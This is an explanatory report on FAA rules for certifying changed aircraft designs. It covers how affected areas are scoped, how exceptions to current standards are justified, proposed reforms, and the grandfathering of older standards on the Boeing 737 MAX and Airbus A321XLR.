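Suppose a manufacturer puts a new wing on an existing airliner. The wing is directly affected, and the part of the fuselage that holds it is indirectly affected because the loads at the attachment points change. The fuselage far ahead of the wing and far behind it starts out as undetermined. Engineers could fit strain gauges along the fuselage and fly the airplane through a set of maneuvers. The affected area extends outward from the wing until the readings match those from the original airplane, and the fuselage beyond that point is unaffected.

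An applicant who doesn't investigate whether a design change affects an area, or whose results are inconclusive, must treat the area as affected. An area also counts as affected if proving that nothing has changed takes as much work as showing compliance again, which can happen in complex systems.

An applicant cannot use existing test data to shrink the affected area. If an old test had enough margin to cover the new loads, the applicant may use it as evidence of compliance, but the current standard still applies to that area by default.

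The committee doesn't specify how closely the readings have to match. Measurements from two flights are never exactly the same, and a more sensitive gauge will find differences farther from the wing. Applicants and the FAA would still need to agree on a tolerance, and could end up arguing about that instead.

### Rules that widen the affected area

Some rules are meant to cover more than one system, so the committee would have applicants check whether such a rule widens the boundary. A large cargo door, for example, would extend the boundary to every principal structural element on the load path between the door and the primary airframe. A software change that adds a cockpit alert would extend it to how the whole cockpit presents information, including whether the new alert could overload the crew in an emergency. This part of the proposal comes closest to answering the 2019 criticism.

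The boundary can spread only so far. An applicant who comprehensively upgrades the flight deck must reassess the safety of all the instrument displays, but not the mechanism that moves the landing gear, because that mechanism plays no part in the displays' functions or the hazards they could cause.

The 2026 criteria could give a different result for the winglet. In 2024 the committee checked which systems could contribute to a loss of control through the stability software. It identified the air data system, which supplies measurements such as airspeed, but left it out of the affected area because the winglet did not change it physically or functionally. The 2026 criteria expand the affected area to all systems that contribute to the failure, so they would apparently include the air data system. On the 737 MAX, MCAS acted on readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, so the source of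 the data was an important part of the hazard.

A wider affected area does not always mean that newer standards apply, though. The committee would class many flight deck software updates as not significant. Scoping these updates thoroughly would reveal more of their effects, but current standards still would not apply by default.

The FAA has not yet adopted the committee's method. In December 2024, the committee understood that a revised circular was weeks away from public comment, but the committee's July 2026 addendum still proposes amendments to the 2016 version.

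### Disclosing new and changed systems early

Regulators can better assess how changes interact if they know about all of them from the start. The 2020 law directed the FAA to require anyone seeking an amended type certificate for a transport category aircraft to list all new systems, and all intended changes to existing ones, in a single document when certification begins. The FAA's *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Submission of Outline of New and Changed Systems* (2023) would implement this requirement.

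The list would cover only what the applicant knows about at the time. An initial list for the 737 MAX could have named MCAS without showing how powerful the system would become.

A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would require every applicant for a type certificate, including an amended or supplemental one, to submit a certification plan with milestones and keep it up to date. Applicants for new and amended certificates for airliners would also have to disclose safety critical information and report design changes that materially alter it. The 2020 law's definition of that information includes the safety assessments for critical systems and any poor handling quality that would break the rules if software did not correct it.

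Companies that modify airliners under supplemental certificates would have to submit certification plans but would not have to make the safety-critical disclosures. The FAA expected the rule to cost little because nearly all applicants already submit these plans and much of the required information, which suggests that the rule would mostly make existing practice enforceable.

Neither the 2023 policy nor the 2024 rule appears to be final. The 2023 policy, on listing new and changed systems, is not among the finished policies that Broderick reported in *FAA Finalizes New Certification Policy*. In its 2024 report for the FAA, the committee expected the rule in the last quarter of 2025. In March 2026 the FAA issued a notice on the same subject, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2026). The FAA uses notices for temporary instructions, so it probably still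 needed a stopgap.

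## How exceptions to current standards are justified

After working out which areas a significant change affects, an applicant can still ask to keep an older standard in some of them. Under section 21.101(b)(3), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, the applicant can argue that meeting the current standard would not contribute materially to the product's safety or would be impractical. An applicant who argues that it would be impractical accepts that the standard would make the aircraft safer, but claims that the gain is too small to justify the cost.

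The applicant argues separately for each standard and each area, so a modified wing might meet the current rule on lightning and an older rule on fatigue. When the FAA estimated the effects of the changed product rule in 2000, it expected about one project in ten to keep older standards on these grounds.

### When a newer standard would add little safety

In its 2016 circular, the FAA accepts this ground for an exception if the existing design, or experience with it, shows a level of safety comparable to that of the latest standard. An exception is most easily justified when an amendment only corrects trivial errors, merges text or clarifies a rule, because the applicant need not adopt such an amendment. In other cases, the applicant has to make an argument about the design.

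One argument for an exception is consistency. Suppose a manufacturer adds a short section to a fuselage and fills it with the same seats and overhead bins as the rest of the cabin. Building only the new rows to the latest standards might not make the airplane materially safer, so the FAA may let those rows meet the old standards.

An applicant can also support an exception with a design feature that exceeds the old standard but falls short of the new one. In the FAA's example, a company adds winglets to an airliner and needs a few new fasteners in the wing's fuel tanks. The latest version of section 25.981 (amendment 25-102) requires structural protection against lightning. The company puts cap seals on the new fasteners, which is more than the old version required but less than the new one does. If the company can show that full compliance would not materially increase safety, the FAA can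 grant the exception. The cap seals then become a fixed part of the approved design.

The FAA doesn't explain how the company would prove that the remaining gap is unimportant. The small number of fasteners presumably helps its case, since a few better-protected ones would do little for a wing full of old ones. But then the old parts of an aircraft help to justify new parts built to old standards, and a manufacturer could repeat the argument with each small change. The requirement to count earlier changes made under the same old standard partly limits this repetition.

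### Service experience and rare failures

The third common argument is a good service record. In the circular, the FAA reasons that it makes little sense to require changes to a well-understood design with an acceptable record just to comply with a new standard. The argument doesn't apply if regulators wrote the new standard because of a deficiency in that design, or if the service experience isn't relevant to the new standard.

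Appendix F of the circular describes the evidence an applicant should provide. The applicant explains how and why the rule has changed, which part of it the design would not meet, and what the relevant feature does. The applicant then presents the product's service record, using sources such as accident reports, repairs, airworthiness directives and warranty claims. The data must cover all relevant experience with the product and relate to the specific hazard. Small airplanes and helicopters may have flown too little to produce good statistics, so records of repairs and parts use may be enough for them.

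The FAA's worked example concerns the fuel valve of an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies an airliner with power when its main engines are off. Amendment 25-40 requires a display that tells the crew whether the valve is open, closed or moving. The hazard is a fire caused by fuel that accumulates over repeated failed starts. A derivative airliner uses the same valve as its predecessors and lacks the display. The applicant calculates from the number of flights that the valve has operated more than 100 million times (the circular has "108 cycles", almost certainly a misprint for 10⁸). The applicant has also improved the electronic controls, which abort the start, alert the crew and block further attempts if the valve is in the wrong position.

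The new controls are probably a better justification than the number of operations, because they interrupt the sequence of failed starts that could lead to a fire. The number of operations is less informative without the number of failures, which the example doesn't include.

Even a spotless record is weak evidence about rare failures. Another appendix to the circular lists two occurrences of an object breaking a fuel tank access cover in 200 million departures of large jets. An airliner model with average covers would have about a 90 percent chance of making 10 million departures without such a break. The FAA's example also lists 18 fuel tank explosions over 200 million departures. A model with average protection against explosions would have about a 41 percent chance of making 10 million departures without one.

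A standard statistical rule is that *n* trials without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. Showing from service experience alone that a catastrophic failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours would therefore take about three billion hours without one. A fleet of 2,000 airplanes, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 400 years to fly that many hours.

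Appendix F partly makes up for this. Under it, applicants should look for recurring faults and their causes, may include data from similar aircraft, and should support the record with test results and safety assessments. This works best for hazards that give some warning, such as a part that wears or cracks before it breaks, and less well for failures that require an unusual combination of events.

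A record also applies only to the conditions in which the aircraft has operated. In one of the FAA's examples, a heavier airliner gets new landing gear that throws debris at different parts of the wing. Even an excellent record for the access covers on the old airplane would not show how well they withstand the new pattern of debris.

### When a newer standard is impractical

Appendix E of the circular sets out one method of comparing costs with safety, and the FAA also accepts others. The applicant identifies how the rule has changed, which hazard it addresses, what harm that hazard has done and how often it is likely to recur. The applicant then rates how well full compliance would deal with the hazard on a five-level scale, which runs from eliminating it in every case to addressing only part of it, with possible harmful side effects. If the newer standard would not materially improve safety,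 the analysis stops there. Otherwise the applicant compares the extra cost with the extra safety.

The costs can include engineering labor, new facilities, materials, fuel and lost revenue. Against them, the applicant sets the savings from compliance, such as avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow, or satisfying several countries' regulators with a single certification effort. Some things do not count as reasons for an exception:

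- the cost of changing compliance documents or drawings
- the size of the company or its financial resources
- money spent on earlier changes to the product

The FAA gives an example of a company that converts passenger airliners into freighters. If a hole opens in a pressurized fuselage, the sudden loss of air can wreck the structure inside. Amendment 25-54 introduced a formula for the size of hole that this structure must survive, and for this airplane the result is 5.74 square feet. The original airplane had to survive a hole of only 1.1 square feet. With the company's reinforcements, the converted airplane can survive a hole of 3.65 square feet in the forward area or 2.65 square feet in the aft area.

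To comply fully, the company would have to make major changes to the floor beams. The FAA accepted that this was impractical and described the design as nearly in full compliance. That seems generous, since the reinforced structure reaches 64 percent of the required hole size at the front and 46 percent at the back. But it is a large improvement on the original airplane.

In two other examples from the circular, both involving an airliner with a longer fuselage, the FAA insisted on the current standard. One concerns access covers exposed to debris from new landing gear. The other concerns fuel tank system wiring, where the current rule mainly adds mandatory maintenance limits to keep ignition sources out of the tank.

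| | Fuel tank access covers | Structure after pressure loss | Fuel tank wiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past occurrences in 200 million departures | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Assumed flights per airplane each day | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Expected rate for 2,000 airplanes | One in 27 years | One in 34 years | One in 3 years |
| Cost of compliance | Minor | Major modifications to floor beams | Minor |
| FAA's decision | Current standard | Older standard allowed | Current standard |

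The expected rates follow from the FAA's figures if all 2,000 airplanes are in service at once and the historical rate continues. They overstate what compliance would achieve, because a standard may not prevent every accident. The FAA estimated that the current rule and related airworthiness directives would together prevent 25 to 75 percent of fuel tank explosions.

The access covers and the freighter have similar expected rates, so the different decisions seem to depend on the cost of compliance and on the improvements the freighter company had already made. But the FAA gives no monetary figures in any of the three cases, so applicants can't tell what cost would be too high. The access covers are also an easy case because airlines need impact-resistant covers under their operating rules anyway, and the FAA considers weak covers in an exposed location unsafe enough to prevent certification.

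The FAA acknowledges that clear criteria are hard to specify. It has found that the process is easier for applicants when they and the FAA agree early that the effort would be out of proportion, which may be obvious without a detailed analysis. Early agreement saves work in clear cases, but it also makes the outcome depend on the judgment of the people involved.

### The proposed definitions

Neither the regulation nor the circular has a short definition of either ground, so the FAA asked an industry committee, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, to write definitions. In recommendation A13 of its 2026 addendum, the committee proposes that a newer standard does not contribute materially when its intended safety benefit has "limited effectiveness" on the product. Under the circular, the applicant has to show that the aircraft is already about as safe as the new standard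 would make it. The committee discusses that comparison in its reasoning but leaves it out of the definition. An applicant could therefore argue that a standard works poorly on its aircraft without showing that anything else controls the hazard.

Under Recommendation A14, compliance would count as impractical if it added technical risk and complexity not already present in the product, or took effort beyond the scope of the intended change, without a commensurate gain in safety. The applicant would also have to show that the aircraft was adequately safe without full compliance. Including technical risk is useful, because redesigning a part that works can introduce new faults. But it is unclear whether the condition about safety gains applies to technical risk or only to effort. If it applies only to effort, an applicant could cite technical risk even when the new standard would prevent many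 accidents.

The reference to scope could also make exceptions easier to get. A company might plan a modest modification and then argue that meeting a current standard would require more work than it intended to do. Appendix E instead compares the cost of compliance with the safety benefit, regardless of the size of the original project.

### The burden of proof

For a significant change, the current standard applies unless the FAA finds that one of the grounds for an exception is met. The applicant must provide the supporting data and analysis. If the results are inconclusive, the circular recommends further discussion with the FAA, and the applicant has no exception in the meantime.

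The applicant therefore bears the burden of justifying an exception, but also does most of the analysis. The applicant predicts how often accidents will happen, rates how effective the new standard would be, and estimates what compliance would cost. The FAA acknowledges that ratings of effectiveness are normally subjective and asks applicants to document their assumptions. An applicant that wants an exception has a reason to choose assumptions that favor one.

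The FAA can check an applicant's claims against some independent information. When it adopts a standard, it often publishes an estimate of what compliance would cost on a new airplane, which it can compare with the applicant's figures. Changing an existing design can cost more than building the same feature into a new one, so a higher figure isn't necessarily inflated. The agency can also look at the rule's history to see which accidents led to it.

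### Limits on exceptions

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an exception can't use a version of a standard older than the one in the existing certification basis. If the applicant uses an earlier amendment of one rule, earlier amendments of any directly related rules apply too. The applicant can also choose a version between the old one and the current one.

This minimum does not always rise when an aircraft improves. The FAA gives the example of an airliner sold without a cabin interior. To meet its own operating requirements, the first operator installs seats that comply with section 25.562, a crash standard that is not in the airplane's original certification basis. A later owner without those requirements replaces the interior. If the new interior is not a significant change, the FAA applies the original certification basis, so the new seats need not meet section 25.562.

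Some rules apply even when the FAA grants an exception. Section 25.2 applies certain later standards to changes in older airliners, and sections 27.2 and 29.2 do the same for helicopters. Airliners must also meet the applicable provisions of part 26, which covers continuing safety improvements, or a corresponding newer amendment to part 25. If the FAA later makes the part 25 rule stricter, an applicant may seek an exception from the stricter version but must still meet part 26. An exception doesn't excuse an airline from the operating rules.

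The certification basis as a whole must be adequate. The FAA checks whether the chosen standards give an appropriate level of safety for the change and whether the design has any unsafe features. In the fuel tank example, the FAA would consider a basis without amendment 25-40 inadequate, because earlier versions don't deal properly with ignition in the tanks. The applicant would have to meet a later version even if the ordinary rules on exceptions allowed the old one.

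#### Novel features

Under section 21.101(d), the special conditions for a novel feature must provide a level of safety equal to that of the regulations in force on the date of application. But the FAA says in the circular that where older standards remain in the certification basis, the special conditions must provide a level of safety consistent with that basis. These two levels could differ when most of the basis is old, in which case the regulation should prevail.

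The FAA's June 2026 proposal to turn frequently issued special conditions into ordinary part 25 rules could unexpectedly make it easier for changed aircraft to avoid those requirements. An applicant now has to meet a special condition even if the design change is not significant. Once the FAA has put the same requirement in part 25, current regulations cover the feature and section 21.101(d) no longer applies. The applicant could then propose an older version of part 25 that lacks the requirement. The adequacy check should catch this, but it is currently in the circular, not in section 21.101.

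#### Late projects

An application to change a design lapses after five years for an airliner and three years for any other product, unless the applicant extends it. If the applicant extends an application for a significant change, newer standards apply, and the applicant may seek exceptions to them on the usual grounds. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee writes that a large portion of significant changes can't be finished within the time allowed.

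### Gentler rules for small and special aircraft

For small aircraft, section 21.101(c) starts from the existing certification basis. If a change is significant in an area, the FAA works forward through later amendments until it reaches an appropriate one, and the applicant can object to that amendment on either of the usual grounds. The FAA also treats a change as significant in an area if it includes new features not foreseen in the old rules.

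The current Code of Federal Regulations applies this less strict rule to level 1 and level 2 low-speed airplanes, which carry no more than six passengers, as well as to aircraft under the weight limits. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, so a change to the engine itself follows the ordinary rule even when the engine is on a small airplane.

Under section 21.101(f), the FAA decides which current airworthiness requirements are appropriate for gliders, airships, former military aircraft and other special types. For some aircraft approved only for special purposes, it typically assumes that the latest standards would not add materially to safety or would be impractical, so the exception is nearly the default. But if an owner replaces piston engines with turboprops and the original rules did not cover turbines, the FAA applies later amendments.

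In amendment 23-64, the FAA replaced its detailed rules for small airplanes with broad safety objectives and let applicants propose detailed ways to meet them. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee points out that an old rule about a specific part is hard to compare with a general objective. FAA guidance lets applicants compare the old rule with amendment 23-63, the last detailed version, instead, except for loss of control and flight in icing, where the level of safety changed. If the comparison shows that the newer standard matters, the airplane must meet the corresponding rule in amendment 23-64.

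### Recording the conditions of an exception

An exception may depend on a feature such as cap seals or a reinforced floor. In the freighter example, the FAA accepted the 25-0 version of the pressure rule. If the certificate listed only that version, a company planning a later modification might not realize that the exception depended on the stronger floor. The FAA therefore tells its staff to describe such features on the type certificate data sheet, the public summary of what it has approved, so that later changes preserve them.

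The regulation has no name for these features. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Final Report* (2024) recommends that the FAA recognize them as "additional design requirements and conditions" and keep recording them on data sheets (recommendation 13). In recommendation A16 of the 2026 addendum, the committee proposes a definition and a new sentence in section 21.101(b)(3). In 2019, the international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX had noted the FAA's use of such conditions and asked the agency to define them.

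A condition would require more safety than the old certification basis but less than the latest standards. It would apply to only one design. The exception would become invalid if a later change or repair reduced safety below the level the condition specified. This is a stronger safeguard than a description on a data sheet, because the manufacturer would have to keep meeting the condition to keep using the older standard.

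The committee acknowledges the authorities' concern that such conditions could lead to inconsistent exceptions. Companies would negotiate the conditions with the FAA case by case, and two companies with similar designs might get different terms. A 2024 draft FAA order would allow conditions with every kind of exception in section 21.101(b), which is more than the committee wants.

#### A standard format for certificates

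A well-chosen condition is of little use if people can't find it. The FAA reports in its 2022 summary of the regulators' recommendations that, as MITRE had found, data sheets differ in content and format, even between models of the same aircraft. The regulators asked for complete records of every certification basis, including exceptions, and thought a common format would help.

In its 2024 report, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee recommended guidance on how to identify affected areas on data sheets. In recommendation A23 of its 2026 addendum, it proposed a standard table for both type certificates and supplemental type certificates. Each row would list a section of the regulations, its title, the amendment level, the affected area and any notes. Supplemental certificates need the table most, because the FAA has no standard format for their certification basis and some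 certificates describe the change so broadly that readers can't tell which areas it affected.

The table would make it easier to find old standards, but it has no column for why an old standard applies. A reader who saw an earlier amendment listed for an affected area might not know whether the FAA had found that the change was not significant, that the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety, or that compliance was impractical. To keep the table simple, the committee would also stop recording whether an applicant had chosen a later amendment voluntarily, which would make it harder to tell how the applicant and the FAA arrived at the certification basis.

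### Public comment and the future of the impracticality exception

The strongest proposal is to abolish the impracticality exception. Most of the international authorities favored this in 2022, though a few had concerns. According to the FAA, two authorities proposed merging the two grounds into one and replacing the calculation of labor and money with a broader assessment of effort. Most of the group liked the principles but wanted to see how the proposal would work in practice.

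In the United States, abolishing the impracticality exception would push applicants toward exemptions, for which the FAA already seeks public comment. An applicant has to show that an exemption would not adversely affect safety, or that it would provide at least as much safety as the rule it replaces. That would be harder to show than impracticality, which allows some loss of safety if the cost of avoiding it is too high.

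In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress directed the FAA to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before the agency approves an impracticality exception. In recommendation A21, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee suggests that the applicant and the FAA first agree on a proposal and remove confidential information from it. The FAA would then post the proposal on its website for draft documents, respond to comments, and publish a memorandum with its decision.

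Under this process, outsiders could see the argument for an exception before the decision was final. But the two sides would already have agreed by then, so commenters would have to persuade the FAA to change its mind. The committee would also let the FAA skip the comment period if it had already sought comments on a similar proposal, or if it found the level of safety high enough that comments were unlikely to add anything. That last exemption is hard to justify, because public comment is partly meant to show whether the agency has misjudged the level of safety.

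The committee would put the commitment to seek comments in the new rule's preamble, which explains the rule but is not part of its text. The commitment would be easier to enforce in section 21.101 itself.

Comments would be required only for exceptions based on impracticality. An applicant could avoid them by arguing instead that the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety, and many exceptions could be justified on either ground. The reinforced freighter, for example, got its exception because full compliance was impractical, but the company might have argued that its stronger floor already provided most of the safety benefit. The FAA would have to enforce the distinction between the two grounds, or applicants could avoid comments on the exceptions that most need outside scrutiny.

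No committee member voted against the addendum that contains these proposals. Six members approved it with a comment or exception: Boeing, Bombardier, ATR, Airbus Helicopters and two trade associations.

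## Derivative airliners and the dispute over grandfathering

The Boeing 737 shows how far an airliner can develop on one type certificate. The FAA approved the first model, the 737-100, in December 1967 and the largest, the 737-10, in October 2026, both under certificate A16WE. Boeing certified the later models as changes to existing ones, so parts of a new 737 can still meet standards from the 1960s. Both critics and defenders call this practice grandfathering.

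### How much the 737 has grown

The figures below come from the FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2018) and EASA's European data sheet (2025). Boeing sells the 737-8 and 737-9 as the MAX 8 and MAX 9.

| | 737-100 | 737-900ER | 737-8 | 737-9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA approval | December 1967 | April 2007 | March 2017 | February 2018 |
| Length | 28.7 m | 42.1 m | 39.5 m | 42.1 m |
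| Highest takeoff thrust per engine | 15,500 lb | 27,300 lb | 29,317 lb | 29,317 lb |
| Passenger limit | 113 or 124 | 220 | 189 | 220 |

Example 32 in the industry committee's 2024 report for the FAA describes an unnamed airplane that is probably the 737-8. The 737-8's most powerful engines produce 109 percent more thrust than the 737-100's least powerful ones, which matches the increase listed in the example. The unnamed airplane also has fly-by-wire spoilers, which Boeing introduced to the 737 with the MAX.

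Example 32 scored one point too few to require a new type certificate. If that example is the 737-8, the committee's method would have let Boeing keep amending the 1967 certificate even with the first 737 as the fixed baseline.

### Which standards the MAX meets

Boeing applied to add the 737-8 to the certificate on January 27, 2012, as a derivative of the 737-800, according to the FAA (2016). The data sheet lists June 30, 2012 as the application date for the certification basis, without explanation. The FAA approved the airplane slightly more than five years after the January application, so Boeing may have needed a later date to stay within the time limit.

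The certification basis for the 737-8 and 737-9 is part 25 through amendment 25-137, with exceptions under section 21.101. Boeing also met the later amendment 25-141 for gusts, engine failure and other loads.

The data sheet lists an amendment level for each rule, but a low number doesn't always indicate an exception. Section 25.671, the general rule on control systems, is listed at amendment 25-23, from 1970, because the FAA had not revised it again by 2012. The windshield rule is listed at its original 1965 version for the 737-8 and at amendment 25-38 for the 737-9. EASA lists its own windshield rule as an exception for both models, so here the low number does reflect an older standard. Readers need to know each rule's history to tell the two cases apart.

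Many rules on performance are at recent levels. The rule on stall speed is at 25-121, for example, and the one on takeoff speeds is at 25-135. In other cases, most of the airplane meets a newer version while certain parts keep an older one. These are some of the entries for the 737-8:

| Rule | Newer amendment | Older amendment and where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage tolerance (25.571) | 25-132 | 25-86 for parts of the rule on the wing, fuselage and tail, with extra conditions |
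| Fasteners (25.607) | 25-23 | 25-0 for the aileron and elevator actuators and some other flight control parts |
| Brakes (25.735) | 25-108 | 25-72 for most of the mechanical brake control system |
| Doors (25.783) | 25-114 for the forward access door | 25-72 for the entry, galley and cargo doors |
| Emergency landing (25.561) | 25-91 | 25-0 for passenger seats |

The entry, galley and cargo doors also don't have to meet the older rule's requirement for a way to prevent pressurization. The FAA notes that this requirement did not exist before amendment 25-54. Passenger seats don't have to meet two parts of the dynamic crash rule, section 25.562, which limit head injuries and the load on the thigh bones.

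The most important old standard may be the original 1965 version of section 25.1309, which covers equipment and systems. In 1970 the FAA added the principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be. EASA lists the 1965 version among the MAX's exceptions, with conditions in a separate document. On the earlier 737-900ER, the FAA allowed that version only for systems that were neither new nor significantly modified. A modern 737 can therefore have older systems that meet only the 1965 version alongside new ones that meet a later version.

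The entry doors on the two MAX models also meet different amendments, 25-88 on the 737-9 and 25-72 on the 737-8. This is probably because an exception can't go back further than the existing certification basis, and the 737-9's predecessor, the 737-900ER, had a newer basis than the 737-8's predecessor, the 737-800.

Later derivatives can lose some of the old exceptions. In the data sheet for the 737-900ER, six of the 23 rows of exceptions include the original 1965 version of part 25. Two of those six, on bird strikes and on position indicators for flaps and similar devices, apply to parts that Boeing had not significantly modified. The entire MAX meets the amendment 25-23 version of both rules.

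Some exceptions restrict later changes. EASA excused the MAX from a security rule, CS 25.795(c)(2), because the design already had suitable security features. In return, nobody may modify the aircraft in a way that reduces the separation of flight-critical systems or makes them less likely to survive damage, unless they show compliance with the rule.

### The exception for crew alerts

Section 25.1322 covers how an airplane alerts its pilots. In 2010 the FAA rewrote it to require a consistent hierarchy of warnings, cautions and advisories, so that pilots can tell which problem to deal with first. The new version was in force when Boeing applied to certify the MAX.

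EASA's data sheet allows the 737-8, the 737-9 and the high-capacity 737-8200 to meet an older European version of the rule, but it does not include the reason. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had persuaded the FAA in 2014 that full compliance would be impractical and too expensive. According to AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications*, Boeing also resisted the newer standard because it wanted to keep the same system across all MAX models.

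The two MAX crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, led to a 20-month grounding, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. In both accidents, the false angle-of-attack reading that triggered MCAS also set off several alerts, which the pilots had to interpret while struggling to control the airplane. A modern alerting system might have helped them, but the accidents do not prove it would have saved them.

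The 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying a transport airplane without a modern crew alerting system after December 27, 2022, even as an amendment to an old certificate. The FAA approved the 737-8200 in March 2021, before the deadline, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were behind schedule.

Congress changed the law in December 2022. The requirement now covers only applications submitted on or after December 27, 2020, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). Boeing had applied for both models before then, so neither needed the full system.

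In exchange, Congress required two safety enhancements on every MAX:

- a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other measurements and so provides a check on the airplane's physical sensors
- a means of shutting off false stall warnings and overspeed alerts

Boeing may also use equivalents of the enhancements. Starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the agency may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for a MAX that lacks them. Starting three years after that certification, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

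The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, after requiring updates to its flight control software and crew alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The deadlines are therefore October 2027 for newly built airplanes and October 2029 for the existing fleet.

Boeing plans to make the angle-of-attack system standard on every new MAX and to offer a retrofit for those in service, according to *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (Choi, 2026), an article on Boeing's website. But even after 2029, the law does not require the MAX to meet the current version of section 25.1322. The shutoff switch addresses the part of the rule on alerts caused by faults, and the angle-of-attack system makes some false alerts less likely, but neither gives pilots the full hierarchy of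 messages that a new design must have.

### The A321XLR's rear fuel tank

The Airbus A321XLR is a long-range derivative of the A321neo, and its certification shows how regulators can add requirements to an old design. Airbus built an extra fuel tank into the rear fuselage, so the airplane's skin forms part of the tank. Existing rules rely on insulation in the lower fuselage to slow an outside fire, but the tank sits where that insulation would normally go.

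EASA was concerned that a fire under the airplane might leave passengers too little time to escape. Both EASA and the FAA wrote special conditions to address the hazard. The FAA's condition requires the lower half of the fuselage to resist fire penetration along the length of the tank. Boeing, Airbus's main competitor, had made the reasonable technical point to EASA that a tank built into the structure provides less redundancy than a separate one.

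Airbus could not avoid this requirement by citing the older A321's certification basis, because the older rules did not cover such a tank. The MAX has special conditions for the same reason. For example, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2016) specified how the 737-8's structure must withstand rolling maneuvers. EASA lists 20 special conditions for the MAX family, including ones on lithium batteries, lightning and the loss of an engine fan blade.

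The two cases also differ in how much outsiders could see. The FAA publishes special conditions in the Federal Register. It put the special condition on rolling maneuvers into effect immediately, but still invited comments and said it might change the text. It did not have to seek comments on the crew alerting exception, although an exception that lowers a requirement seems to need outside scrutiny at least as much as a special condition does.

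### The case for keeping older standards

Supporters of grandfathering argue that a design with a long service record has already shown most of its weaknesses. Redesigning a part that works can introduce new faults, which is one reason the FAA in 2000 let unaffected areas keep their old standards. This argument is strongest for parts whose conditions have stayed the same, such as a door in an unaltered section of fuselage, and weaker for systems that interact with new software or engines.

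Boeing's main argument in the alerting dispute was that the MAX 10 should have the same alerting system as the MAX 8, because a pilot who flew both in the same week would otherwise have to remember two sets of messages and procedures. Such commonality also reduces training. EASA treats the 737-8 and the 737-9 as one type for cabin crew when the 737-9's extra exits are not in use, and both are variants of the older 737-900ER. Airlines value commonality, and Boeing (2026) advertises the MAX family's common architecture.

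But manufacturers can also achieve commonality by improving the older airplanes. Boeing is now doing this with the angle-of-attack system, which it developed for the MAX 10 and will extend to the rest of the family. The argument from commonality is therefore mainly about the cost of retrofits and the risks of the transition, when pilots may fly both versions.

Another argument is that strict standards can prevent useful improvements. If every change required full recertification, a manufacturer might keep selling the old model unchanged, and passengers would get neither the latest standards nor the partial improvement. The Experimental Aircraft Association made a similar argument about small aircraft before the 2000 rule. Such claims are hard to test because nobody can count the improvements companies decided not to make.

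The chairs of the industry committee add, in their introduction to its 2024 report for the FAA, that technology has "far outpaced" the airworthiness standards. That would make compliance with the newest rule an imperfect measure of how modern a design is. It is a good reason to update the rules and to recognize features that exceed them, but it doesn't show that an older rule is adequate. Manufacturers should often find the latest standard easy to meet if modern technology is well ahead of it.

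### The case against

The FAA itself made the basic case against grandfathering in 1997, when it said that repeated changes to old certificates let newly built products avoid recent standards. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority objected that areas unaffected by a change can keep old standards indefinitely. The MAX's data sheet supports that objection, since some of the airplane's parts are still held to rules from 1965.

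Regulators often revise standards after accidents or to deal with newly understood hazards. A grandfathered part that meets only the earlier version of a revised standard may lack protection that regulators now consider necessary for a new airplane. A rule's age alone does not show that it is dangerous, since some old rules have never needed revision.

Critics also point to commercial incentives. A manufacturer saves money by keeping a change from being classed as significant, or by persuading the FAA that a newer standard is impractical. It can also save its customers money by keeping a new model similar to the old one. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each MAX if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. That gave Boeing a strong reason to avoid differences that pilots would have to learn,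 including ones that might improve safety.

Pilots disagreed about the alerting deadline. In 2022, the Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, opposed an extension because it thought modern alerts would reduce confusion when several systems failed at once. Its members would have had to fly the mixed fleet that Boeing warned about, so its position weakens the claim that pilots necessarily benefit from keeping the old system.

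Passengers can easily find out that they are booked on a 737-8, but not that its entry doors meet an older amendment than those on a 737-9. The data sheet is public, but it runs to about 100 pages and usually omits the reasons for exceptions. Airlines and passengers therefore depend on the FAA to decide how much safety a manufacturer may trade for lower cost.

### What accident rates can show

Accident statistics do not settle the dispute. Boeing's published accident rates show that the 737 models it introduced in the late 1990s have had far fewer fatal accidents per flight than the 737-100 and 737-200. Those later models were derivatives held to many old standards, so grandfathering is compatible with a very good safety record. But the older models flew mostly in decades when pilot training, navigation and warnings of nearby terrain were worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect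 of the design.

Airbus publishes fatal accident rates for four generations of airliners, grouped by technology. The rates are lowest for the fourth generation, which has fly-by-wire controls that keep the airplane within safe limits. These figures don't compare new designs with derivatives, because the fourth generation includes derivatives such as the A321neo, and the categories depend on cockpit technology rather than on how many exceptions a certification basis contains.

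A better study would compare airplanes of similar age and use, some with an exception to a particular rule and some without, and count only the accidents that the rule is meant to prevent. Such accidents are so rare that even a large fleet might not have enough of them to give a clear answer.

### MITRE's case against an age limit

The research organization MITRE, which studied two possible reforms for the FAA, found "no clear safety benefit" in barring amendments to type certificates after a fixed time, according to Aviation Week's *FAA’s Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*.

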